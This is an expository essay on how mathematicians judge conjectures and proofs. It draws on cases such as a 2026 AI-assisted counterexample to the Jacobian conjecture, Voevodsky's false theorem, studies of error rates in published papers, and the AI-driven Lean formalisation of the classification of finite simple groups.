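Opinion on the Jacobian conjecture was much less firm than on unit distances. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that several mathematicians, among them Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, produced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. Computations had confirmed the conjecture in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100. Harvard's course page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book as saying that people widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions but suspected it was false in higher ones. According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Jacobian conjecture*, there was no compelling reason to believe the conjecture,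 and no compelling evidence for the suspicion that it fails when there are many variables.

In July 2026, four months before his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

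*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Very close to (0, 0, 0), all products of variables are negligible, which leaves *P* ≈ *z*, *Q* ≈ *y* and *R* ≈ 2*x*. Swapping *x* and *z* gives a mirror image, and the 2 doubles volumes, so the determinant there is −2. Checking other points requires calculating nine derivatives and combining them, and every term that contains a variable cancels.

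Yet three different points go to the same place. At (0, 0, −1/4) only the first term of *P* is not zero, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have *xy* = −3/2, so 1 + *xy* = −1/2 and 4 + 3*xy* = −1/2. Then:

- *P* = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- *Q* = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- *R* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists with the other two. Checking it needs no new calculation, because changing the signs of both *x* and *y* leaves *P* unchanged and reverses the signs of *Q* and *R*, which are zero. Since the map sends all three points to the same value, it has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

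Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked all this in the proof assistant Isabelle. They also covered every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. They made no claim about two dimensions, and in November 2026 *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* still described that case as open.

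Gao (2026) explains the geometric idea behind these arbitrary-looking formulas in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. The map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Two tangents to a circle pass through any point outside it, so if you slide along every tangent line in turn, you reach that point twice. With a more complicated curve, you may reach it three times or more. Gao uses the same idea to build counterexamples that send as many points as you like to a typical point.

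Readers needed advanced number theory to check the unit-distance disproof, but anyone who can multiply fractions can check that Alpöge's map sends three different points to the same point. The check doesn't depend on how he or the model came up with the map. Mathematicians had missed this short formula for 87 years, probably because there are so many polynomial maps to search. Van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the Jacobian conjecture a quarter of a century earlier, has since described a simpler route to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

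### When checking cases misleads

Several false conjectures in number theory passed every test people could run for a long time. In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of each whole number, including repetitions, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He noticed that wherever he stopped counting, at least half of the numbers so far had an odd number of factors. After checking up to 1,500, he conjectured that this always holds. This is plausible because primes have one factor, which is odd, and other numbers seem equally likely to have an odd or an even number. But in 1958 C. B. Haselgrove proved that the pattern must fail somewhere, and *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (Baker, 2024) gives 906,150,257 as the first place where it does.

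Franz Mertens made a related conjecture in 1897. It concerns a running total, counting up from 1, that adds 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors, subtracts 1 for each with an odd number, and skips any number divisible by a square larger than 1. Mertens proposed that for every *n* greater than 1, the total up to *n* lies between −√*n* and √*n*. His tables supported this, and so did much longer computer searches. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture, though their proof did not identify a number at which the total leaves these bounds.

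The estimate li(*x*) for π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*, is a third case. It is slightly too large at a million, and too large at all the other values in the usual tables. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that π(*x*) nevertheless overtakes li(*x*) infinitely often. Stanley Skewes later calculated an enormous upper bound for where this first happens, which mathematicians have since reduced to a little over 10³¹⁶.

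These examples have a common cause. All three quantities behave like a sum of many waves, one for each zero of the zeta function, and each wave rises and falls at its own pace. Each conjecture fails only where enough of the waves peak together, which is rare and has few chances to happen among small numbers.

Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, concluded that checking cases gives no support at all to a claim about every number. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so the ones we can test are always small compared with the rest. This makes our sample biased, because the properties of numbers depend on their size. Primes and squares, for instance, become rarer as numbers get larger.

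In his 2024 paper, he still thinks the sample is biased, but now says the bias helps. If you want to know whether any human can lift a certain weight, a thousand professional athletes are a better test than a thousand people chosen at random. Small numbers are a similarly good test because they have so many special properties. The numbers up to 1,000 include the smallest prime (also the only even one), the smallest perfect number, and all three numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers (0, 1 and 144). A general claim often fails in such unusual cases, so holding in them is some evidence that the claim is true.

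This is convincing for claims that might fail at some unusual number, but less so for claims about slow growth or rare alignments. Baker himself makes an exception for conjectures that are more likely to fail at larger sizes. His example is the claim that no number is a sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319. Pólya's, Mertens's and Skewes's examples seem to be of the same kind, as does the unit-distance conjecture.

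Before 1958, mathematicians had reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture even though it held in every case they had tested. They had shown that it implied certain exact relations between the zeros of the zeta function, and they thought such relations unlikely.

### What makes an unproved statement credible

Gowers explains the difference between good and bad evidence with two patterns of reasoning that Pólya described. Suppose a conjecture *A* implies a statement *B*, and *B* turns out to be true. *A* becomes much more credible if *B* would have been very unlikely without it, but only slightly more credible if *B* was likely anyway.

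Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows how large the difference is. Since *A* implies *B*, the new probability of *A* is

P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A*) / [P(*A*) + P(*B* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)].

If you start out 50% confident in *A*, and *B* had only a 1% chance of being true if *A* were false, confirming *B* raises your confidence to 99%. It rises to only about 53% if that chance was 90%. Confirming that one more large even number is a sum of two primes likewise adds little support for Goldbach's conjecture, because a large even number can be split in so many ways that at least one is likely to give two primes even if the conjecture is false.

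Although a mathematical statement is either true or false, people speak of how probable it is. Gowers suggests that they are really judging whether there is a reason for it to be true or false. He relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which is that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, number theory explains why *e*^(π√163) is so close to a whole number. So when mathematicians are confident that the digits of π show no bias, they mean that a bias would need an explanation and that they can't imagine what it would be. The first 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of a bias.

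The principle separates the Riemann hypothesis from the two conjectures that failed. A zero off the critical line would imply a strange bias in the primes, and someone would have to explain why so many different tests had found no trace of it. A better arrangement of points, or a polynomial map that sends three points to one, would need no such explanation, because it would just be an object nobody had thought of. Much of the evidence for the unit-distance conjecture was that people had failed to find a better arrangement.

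The Guth–Katz theorem, which had reassured Gowers, fits the weaker of Pólya's patterns. The unit-distance conjecture implied the theorem, but the conjecture is false and the theorem is true, so the theorem was evidently not very improbable without the conjecture. This is much easier to see in hindsight.

Evidence that something does not exist can be stronger than this. The conjecture that P does not equal NP means, roughly, that some problems have answers that a fast method can check but no fast method can find. Computer scientists have found thousands of problems as hard as any whose answers can be checked fast, and fast methods for thousands of others. A single problem on both lists would have refuted the conjecture. In one central problem, a fast method can satisfy 7/8 of a list of conditions, and Johan Håstad proved that a fast method for any larger fraction would make P equal to NP.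 These results count as tests of the conjecture even if nobody was looking for a counterexample.

It would be useful to know how often settled conjectures turned out as experts expected. *Guessing the Truth* (2010), by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, lists wrong guesses. Erik Zeeman, for example, spent almost ten years trying to prove a conjecture about knots in higher dimensions, then one day tried to prove the opposite and succeeded within hours. But a list of mistakes leaves out the correct guesses, so it does not give a success rate. One confirmation and two refutations from 2026 do not either, especially as people remember surprises better than confirmations.

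These cases damage the empirical account less than they seem to. The Riemann hypothesis has passed many varied and demanding tests. The other two conjectures had passed far fewer, and experts knew this about the Jacobian conjecture. But the formal account explains why the mistaken beliefs did so little harm. Because there was no proof, mathematicians called these statements conjectures and did not build on them as if they were theorems.

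### Reliable, but not a proof

Perhaps, then, mathematicians insist on proof only because other evidence is less reliable. We can test this idea because some methods that are not proofs have extremely low error rates. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime.

The test uses the fact that if *n* is prime and *b* is a smaller positive whole number, then *b*^(*n* − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. With *n* = 9 and *b* = 2 we get 2⁸ = 256, which leaves remainder 4, so 9 is not prime and 2 is called a "witness" to this. Some composite (non-prime) numbers pass this check for most choices of *b*, so the Miller–Rabin test also checks intermediate results in the calculation of the power. For any odd composite *n*, at least three quarters of the possible choices of *b* are then witnesses. If you choose *b* at random 40 times, the chance that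 a composite number passes every time is at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in 10²⁴.

The chance that a number that passed is composite differs from this, because it also depends on how common primes are. About one in 700 numbers with 300 digits is prime, and if a random number of that size passes, the chance that it is composite is still below one in 10²¹.

Checking cases of Pólya's conjecture is very different from running the Miller–Rabin test. The test uses values of *b* chosen at random from all the relevant ones, so it does not favour small values, and a theorem limits how often it can fail. Pólya's conjecture covers all the whole numbers, from which nobody can choose uniformly at random, and there is no theorem for how strongly 1,500 successes support it.

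Few published proofs are as reliable as 40 rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test. Hamami's *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* quotes the mathematicians Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey, who estimate that perhaps 50 or 100 people alive could fully digest Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If there is even a 1% chance that all of them overlooked the same error, many computations are more reliable than the proof. Yet mathematicians will not accept "*n* is prime" as a theorem based on the Miller–Rabin test.

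The philosopher Don Fallis argued that caution cannot explain this. Trial division proves that a number is prime by dividing it by every possible factor. For a large number this takes so many steps that an error somewhere is more likely than a wrong answer from the random Miller–Rabin test. According to Fallis, even mathematicians who were extremely afraid of mistakes should therefore prefer Miller–Rabin. If they don't, they must want something from a proof other than a low risk of error.

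Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, proposed that mathematicians want transferability, which means that an expert can become convinced by going through the steps of a proof, without trusting the person who wrote it. A record of a random test lacks this property, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. For example, 2,047 is not prime, since it equals 23 × 89, but it passes the Miller–Rabin test for *b* = 2, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2,047. It passes for 242 of the 2,046 possible choices of *b*. A dishonest author could publish 40 of these as evidence that 2,047 is prime, and every calculation would be correct. Readers can run the test again with their own random numbers, but then they are relying on their own test instead of the author's record.

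This explains why mathematicians accept a long and risky proof but not a safe random test. It also fits Aaronson's point that users of some methods may know when to trust them, while outsiders cannot. Still, many proofs only approach the ideal of transferability, because readers often take cited theorems on trust.

Hamami gives a different answer, though he agrees with Fallis that proofs have no special advantage in reliability. Either method can be made as reliable as one likes, by checking a proof more often or running more rounds of the test. But more rounds only make an error less likely and never rule it out, whereas mathematicians can repair the mistakes they find in a proof, and may eventually have a proof with no mistakes, which guarantees the conclusion. If nobody can repair a mistake, they withdraw the proof. On this view, mathematicians demand that mistakes be found and corrected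 over time, not that every published proof be correct.

Hamami's guarantee depends on somebody finding the mistakes. Even when a proof has none left, a mathematician reading it still has to estimate the chance that everyone has missed one.

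## Voevodsky's false theorem: how errors pass expert readers

In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a false theorem. Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after another mathematician had published a counterexample. He told the story in 2014 in the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was a professor.

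### The theorem and the counterexample

The theorem is in topology. In the late 1970s Alexander Grothendieck had the idea of describing a space by listing its points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on without end. Such a list, together with rules for joining its items, is an ∞-groupoid. Ideally it captures everything about the space that stretching and bending don't change.

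The rules for joining are the difficult part. Suppose every path takes one minute to walk. To join two paths, you walk both at double speed, so the whole still takes a minute. If you join *a* and *b* first and then add *c*, you spend half a minute on *c*, but if you join *b* and *c* first, you spend a quarter of a minute on it. The route is the same but the timing differs, so (*ab*)*c* and *a*(*bc*) are not equal, although you can deform one into the other. A "weak" ∞-groupoid records all such deformations. In a "strict" one, (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*) holds exactly, as do the other laws of joining, which makes calculation much easier. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids are enough to describe every space. As *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) remarks, this would have called the point of the weak ones into question.

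In 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that strict groupoids cannot describe even the surface of an ordinary ball. To see why, imagine rubber sheets stretched over the ball, each with its whole edge gathered at one point. You can join two sheets side by side, *a* ∘ *b*, or one above the other, *a* \* *b*. Let *e* be a blank sheet that never leaves the point. In a strict groupoid, joining *e* to a sheet changes nothing. And if you join four sheets in a square, it makes no difference whether you join the rows first or the columns:

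(*a* ∘ *b*) \* (*c* ∘ *d*) = (*a* \* *c*) ∘ (*b* \* *d*).

These two laws have a surprising consequence:

- *a* \* *b* = (*a* ∘ *e*) \* (*e* ∘ *b*) = (*a* \* *e*) ∘ (*e* \* *b*) = *a* ∘ *b*
- *a* \* *b* = (*e* ∘ *a*) \* (*b* ∘ *e*) = (*e* \* *b*) ∘ (*a* \* *e*) = *b* ∘ *a*

So *a* ∘ *b* and *b* ∘ *a* are exactly equal. In a real space, the law about blank sheets holds only up to deformation, and the same calculation describes a movement in which *a* and *b* slide around each other and change places. They can do this clockwise or anticlockwise, and on the surface of a ball the two movements are different. A strict groupoid cannot represent this difference because it has only an equation in place of the movement.

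Others had come close to Simpson's result. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had shown years earlier that strict groupoids fail if every path must have an exact inverse. Kapranov and Voevodsky knew this, but pointed out that they required inverses only up to deformation. Clemens Berger later proved a negative result, but it covered only the standard way of turning a groupoid back into a space, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had used their own. Simpson's proof allows inexact inverses and covers every method of turning groupoids into spaces that meets a few minimal conditions, including theirs.

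Voevodsky told *Nautilus* that he and Kapranov had proved their claim in all the difficult cases but "never bothered to check" the simple one, where it failed ("In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be," 2015).

### Fifteen years without a verdict

It takes a minute to check that the picture frame refutes Euler's formula, and a few more to check Alpöge's map. But Simpson's counterexample is itself a long proof, which might contain a mistake, and he couldn't say where Kapranov and Voevodsky had gone wrong. He showed that if two of their propositions were true, their main conclusion was false. He suspected that the problem was the identities (the blank sheets above), and conjectured that the theorem would become true if identities, too, held only up to deformation. According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, he concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error.

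Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky thinks the stalemate lasted for two reasons. Simpson had not identified a faulty step, so the mistake could just as well have been his. Mathematicians also rely on trust based on reputation, and both men had strong reputations by then. Other researchers doubted the theorem and did not use it, but nobody challenged the two men.

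Mathematicians could not settle this dispute the way the formal account describes, by splitting the disputed step into smaller ones, because nobody knew which step to split. According to Hadzihasanovic, in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), the subject is notoriously intricate and the 1991 paper gave few details. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that most people seemed to think Simpson was right, but that as far as he knew the location of the mistake was still unclear. His diagnosis in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) was that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated pasting diagrams, the patterns in which higher-dimensional pieces fit together, can be.

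Hadzihasanovic traced the error to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, 29 years after publication. Kapranov and Voevodsky had written that "there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations" from one diagram to another, and Hadzihasanovic gave an example where there is none. But he also proved a version of the main result from the first half of their argument.

In a companion paper, Kapranov and Voevodsky also claimed to have a recipe for making pasting diagrams out of polytopes, which are polyhedra in any number of dimensions. Laplante-Anfossi, Medina-Mardones and Padrol (2025), in *Framed Polytopes and Higher Categories*, found that the recipe can fail from dimension 4 onward. It works for the specific cubes that Kapranov and Voevodsky had singled out and, after a change of sign, for their specific simplices (higher-dimensional relatives of the tetrahedron). But these examples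 were unrepresentative, much as Euler's prisms and pyramids were. For a random simplex, the chance that the recipe fails approaches 100% as the dimension grows.

### The error that frightened Voevodsky

Voevodsky still believed the theorem when he began looking for a proof assistant. He started looking because a mistake in another paper had frightened him.

In 1992–93 Voevodsky wrote a paper that became a basis for motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars from 1993 on and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the subject in Princeton, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He found a weaker, more complicated replacement that still supported every application, and the corrected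 argument appeared in 2006.

Voevodsky thought errors like this were likely to go unnoticed, because in his experience readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument looks like others they know to be correct. By then he was working on even more complicated mathematics, and he could not see who would catch his mistakes. Around 2000 he looked for a proof assistant that could handle this kind of work and found none. He blamed this partly on the foundations of mathematics, because existing systems could not directly express statements about the objects he was studying.

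He therefore developed univalent foundations, whose basic objects are spaces considered up to deformation, rather than sets. Part of the system comes from reversing an idea of Grothendieck's that he and Kapranov had tried to make precise in 1991. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant. He told Nautilus that the false theorem, once he accepted that it was false, was "just like a little present for me", because it strengthened his case. It supports his case well, because a proof assistant would not have accepted the sentence in Lemma 3.4 until somebody supplied the sequence of transformations, which nobody could have done.

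### How often published proofs are wrong

Voevodsky had made two serious errors in about 60 papers. There is very little data on whether that is typical. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) gives what he believes is the only published count of errors.

Lamport searched 84 reviews of published papers that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman read the papers carefully, which few of the journal's reviewers did. Lamport looked for incorrect statements in each paper that its author had believed, leaving out typos and mistakes that were easy to correct. He found them in 28 papers, a third of the total. In 11 of these, or 13% of all 84, a result was false. In the other 17, Bergman had found a wrong proof but had not shown that the result was false.

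People easily confuse these two figures, as Lamport did when he said in several talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) apologised and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

The count comes from one reader in one field, ring theory, and the papers weren't chosen at random. Lamport also had to guess what each author had believed. He is reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 with errors both times. But he admits that he couldn't decide about one review the second time and classified it to match his earlier total, which makes the agreement less impressive. He knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but the empirical account suggests that there should be fewer false results in fields where people can easily calculate examples.

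Joseph Grcar found that mathematics has significantly lower rates of published corrections than other fields, as Frans and Kosolosky (2014) report in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*. But in a passage quoted by the blogger gaddeswarup (2013), he argues that mathematicians' error rates are probably no lower than other researchers' and that "a cultural emphasis on perfection" keeps them from discussing mistakes. He inferred this from how the field works and did not measure it. Gaddeswarup adds that he and a co-author were still listing corrections to a paper from 2003.

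Journals can make correction harder. Theodore Hill found several counterexamples to claims in a 2006 article. By his account, which Frans and Kosolosky quote, the journal's correction left out many of the flaws and introduced a new error, and more than two years later he was still trying to get his counterexamples published.

In *Proof errors*, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein keeps a running list of faulty published proofs, with entries up to October 2026. He started it because the better-known lists contain mostly old examples, which can suggest that the problem has gone away. The list shows what happens to a theorem when its proof fails, but it can't show how common errors are because he collects only errors.

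Some published theorems turn out to be false. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a result in homological algebra that many people used, and in 2002 Amnon Neeman gave a counterexample. A theorem about complex functions, implicit in a faulty 1970 argument by Noel Baker, was not refuted until 2018, and by then others had reused the argument in generalisations. In other cases nobody knows whether the theorem is true. In 2007 Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem that he had published eight years earlier in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals, and wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

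Sometimes the theorem is true but its published proof contains a mistake. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an important paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The repair, which Bloch made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with thirty pages. That much new argument counts against the standard view that authors leave out only what a patient reader could fill in.

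### What referees and readers check

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) asked 27 editors of mathematics journals whether the experts who referee papers should check all the proofs in detail, some of them, or none. Of the 11 who answered, five chose "all" and six chose "some". One of the five added that in practice he was happy to find a referee who checked some. Eleven answers are too few for meaningful percentages, and the survey didn't measure what referees actually do.

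The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson was harsher in 2008. He thought that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, and that somebody just reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if nothing looks wrong. Greiffenhagen's much larger study drew on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals and more than 100 referee reports. He too found that mathematicians acknowledge that peer review does not guarantee correctness, and he notes that checking whether an argument is a proof is surprisingly difficult.

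Löwe concludes that measuring how often mathematics referees agree with each other cannot show whether mathematics is special. Mathematicians may well be able to agree on whether a proof is correct, but they often disagree about whether a result is interesting.

Readers may not catch the errors that referees miss. Frans and Kosolosky describe interviews that Weber held with mathematics professors at an American university. One professor does not check whether a published proof is correct: "If it is in a journal, I assume it is." Others said they do pay attention to correctness. There were too few interviews to show which habit is more common.

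Checking everything would take a great deal of work because published proofs have gaps. The philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes several kinds. An author may leave out a step they worked out, to save space, or leave out a step they never checked. Fallis believes that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs containing steps that nobody has checked. The sentence in Lemma 3.4 seems to have been one of these. Readers often have no source to look up, either. The topologist William Thurston wrote that experts in a field rely on many facts that may have no written proof.

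According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians will not rely on a theorem they have not checked themselves unless several experts say they have checked it. The paper defends this practice by arguing that experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each one lowers the risk that a serious error remains. If five readers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting a mistake, all five would miss it only once in 32 times. But real readers can be far from independent. Whole seminars missed the mistake in Voevodsky's lemma, probably because they all trusted the author and found the argument familiar.

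### Whether reuse exposes errors

A common reply is that most of these mistakes do not matter. The philosopher David Corfield (2008), in *Reliability*, answered Nathanson that the more people use a result, the more closely they examine its proof and the more likely they are to find other proofs. A result on which little depends may escape this scrutiny, but an error in it does less harm. Doron Zeilberger, quoted by Cook, compares most papers to leaves, because nobody uses them to prove anything else. The results that people use often are mostly lemmas, whose proofs are easy to understand once you know them. In the discussion under Corfield's post, the mathematical physicist John Baez added that when he finds a mistake, he often sees how to fix it two minutes later.

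The Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem fits this reply. It was wrong for decades, but other researchers did not build on it after Simpson's paper. The motivic lemma fits less well, because experts used it for years without noticing the error. Aaronson describes a similar experience in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*. He had relied on one of his own lemmas in about half a dozen later papers before listeners at a lecture series in Barbados found a problem. The errors in both lemmas came to light when somebody followed the argument step by step in a lecture room.

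Reuse can also spread errors. Eight of Bergman's first 51 papers contained false results, and two of those eight were wrong because they relied on two of the other six.

Using a false lemma may not expose the error, because the applications may need only the part that is true. The weaker lemma that Voevodsky eventually proved was enough for every application, so nobody could have reached a false conclusion through them. Crelle's readers were in the same position when they applied Euler's formula to cubes. The reply therefore explains why errors do little damage better than it explains how people find them. Roos's false theorem may be another example. One mathematician in the discussion under Corfield's post, though not an expert, had the impression that people had easily repaired the proofs that used it.

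Sometimes an application does depend on the false part of a result, as happened in cryptography. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a proof that an encryption method called OCB2 was secure, and the method became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and practical attacks on the method. Ordinary use could not have revealed the weakness, because genuine messages decrypt correctly whether or not an attacker could forge others.

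This evidence makes it hard to argue that mathematics is reliable because experts read each other's proofs before accepting them. If Lamport's figures are roughly typical, papers with wrong proofs routinely get past referees. Careful reading works well when somebody does it, as Deligne did, but mathematicians use it sparingly. The empirical account predicts wrong proofs of true theorems, but it has more trouble explaining Roos, Baker and OCB2, which were false results that people used for between 14 and 48 years. Three cases taken from a list of errors don't establish a pattern, but they do show that heavy use doesn't guarantee that a result is true.

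Nathanson's example of a proof that most mathematicians have to take on authority was the classification of finite simple groups. Corfield granted that the example was fair, and hoped that somebody would find a much better proof within a century. In October 2026, Bernstein added the classification to his list after the company Axiom Math had found counterexamples to more than 30 published claims in the literature on it.

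## The classification of finite simple groups: many errors, a true theorem

The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one and then another always gives a transformation in the collection, and each transformation can be undone by one in the collection. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, because any of its 6 faces can end up on top in any of 4 orientations. These rotations form a group, and the ways of rearranging a pack of cards form a much larger one.

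Most groups break down into smaller ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The 24 rotations of a cube break down into three groups of 2 elements and one of 3, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. Mathematicians call a group simple if it does not break down. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, even though 60 is not prime.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the full list of finite simple groups:

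- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the 7 rotations of a regular heptagon
- the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
- the groups of Lie type, sixteen infinite families built from finite number systems
- 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

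Most of the work went into proving that there are no others. Finding more examples cannot show this, because the next one might be new.

### A proof nobody had read in full

In 1954 Richard Brauer urged his colleagues to identify simple groups by their involutions, which are transformations that cancel out when done twice, such as swapping two cards. His strategy was to study each involution's centralizer, which is everything in the group that commutes with it (doing the two in either order gives the same result). In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an involution. Brauer's strategy therefore applied to all the difficult cases, and about 100 mathematicians worked through them in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

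According to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2021), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, nobody directed this effort, although Daniel Gorenstein's 16-step plan from 1971 gave the later stages some structure. Gorenstein announced in a 1982 book that the proof had been complete since February 1981, while other accounts give 1983. Both dates are too early, because nobody had finished the case of the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another omitted case.

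Experts knew that the articles contained many mistakes, which they called "local errors", meaning errors that they could fix without disturbing the rest. Some of the papers were so hard that even their reviewers had not followed everything. Paul Fong, reviewing a 260-page paper from 1970, admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts expected only minor errors, which they could correct with existing methods, and did not expect any error to lead to new simple groups.

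Gorenstein acknowledged that many of the arguments were improvised for particular cases, and that one of them might have missed an unknown group. He thought this unlikely because so many people had approached the subject from different directions that every important configuration must have come up repeatedly. Solomon recalled a less comforting conversation, in which David Goldschmidt asked Thompson to imagine that the classification had missed one group and that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found it. When Goldschmidt asked whether he would ever find it, Thompson said, "Absolutely not. No chance."

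### What the computer check found

In October 2026 Axiom Math released a complete proof of the classification in Lean. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which is about 43.1 million lines long. Lean's main library of mathematics, which many contributors have built since 2017, had 1.9 million lines in 2025. An earlier team took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem alone.

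Axiom describes most of the errors found as minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But in 34 places the formal proof had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way. Samoilova (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that some of these places involve statements with counterexamples. By Bernstein's count, most of the 34 would involve such statements.

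*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, gives more detailed examples of such errors. The project used AI to formalise several major parts of the classification, including the Feit–Thompson theorem, in about seven months. Two books on that theorem contained the same misprint in a definition, M instead of H. The program repeatedly failed to prove a proposition from the misprinted definition. A person then read the proposition's published proof and saw from it what the definition should have been. Elsewhere, a lemma was false as stated because it left out the condition that a certain group has an odd number of elements. The author had used the lemma only where that was already known, so the omission did no harm.

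They also found a false theorem in Bertram Huppert's textbook *Endliche Gruppen I*, which is meant to list all the subgroups of certain groups built from a number system with *p*^*f* elements. One entry covers subgroups that combine a group of *p*^*m* elements with a cyclic group of *t* elements. The entry requires *t* to divide both (*p*^*m* − 1)/*d* and *p*^*f* − 1. The *d* is in the wrong place, and *t* should instead divide both *p*^*m* − 1 and (*p*^*f* − 1)/*d*.

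This error shows up in a case small enough to check by hand. For *p* = 3 and *f* = 2, *d* is 2 and the large group consists of the even rearrangements of six cards. With *m* = 1, Huppert's version allows only *t* = 1, because (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The correct version also allows *t* = 2, which divides both 3 − 1 and (9 − 1)/2. There is indeed a subgroup with 3 × 2 = 6 elements. Its elements rearrange the first three cards in any way, and swap the fourth and fifth whenever the number of swaps would otherwise be odd.

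### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem Axiom found was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Normal subgroups are the subgroups along which a group breaks down. Let O(*G*) be the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements. A group *G* is unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer *C* such that O(*C*) is not contained in O(*G*) (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*).

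The 120 rearrangements of five cards form an unbalanced group. The involution that swaps the first two cards commutes with 12 rearrangements, which either swap those two or leave them alone, and put the other three in any order. The largest normal subgroup of odd order in these 12 has 3 elements, the two that cycle the last three cards and the one that changes nothing. But the normal subgroups of the whole group have 1, 60 and 120 elements, so O(*G*) contains only the rearrangement that changes nothing.

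The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and mathematicians need it to show that no simple group is missing from the main list. While translating its published 1986 proof for *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem. According to Cook, the proof depends on an assertion that has counterexamples. In Lakatos's terms these counterexamples are local, because they refute a step and not the conclusion. The theorem is true, and the team proved it by another route. Completing the classification also took some new mathematics, including a result in group theory.

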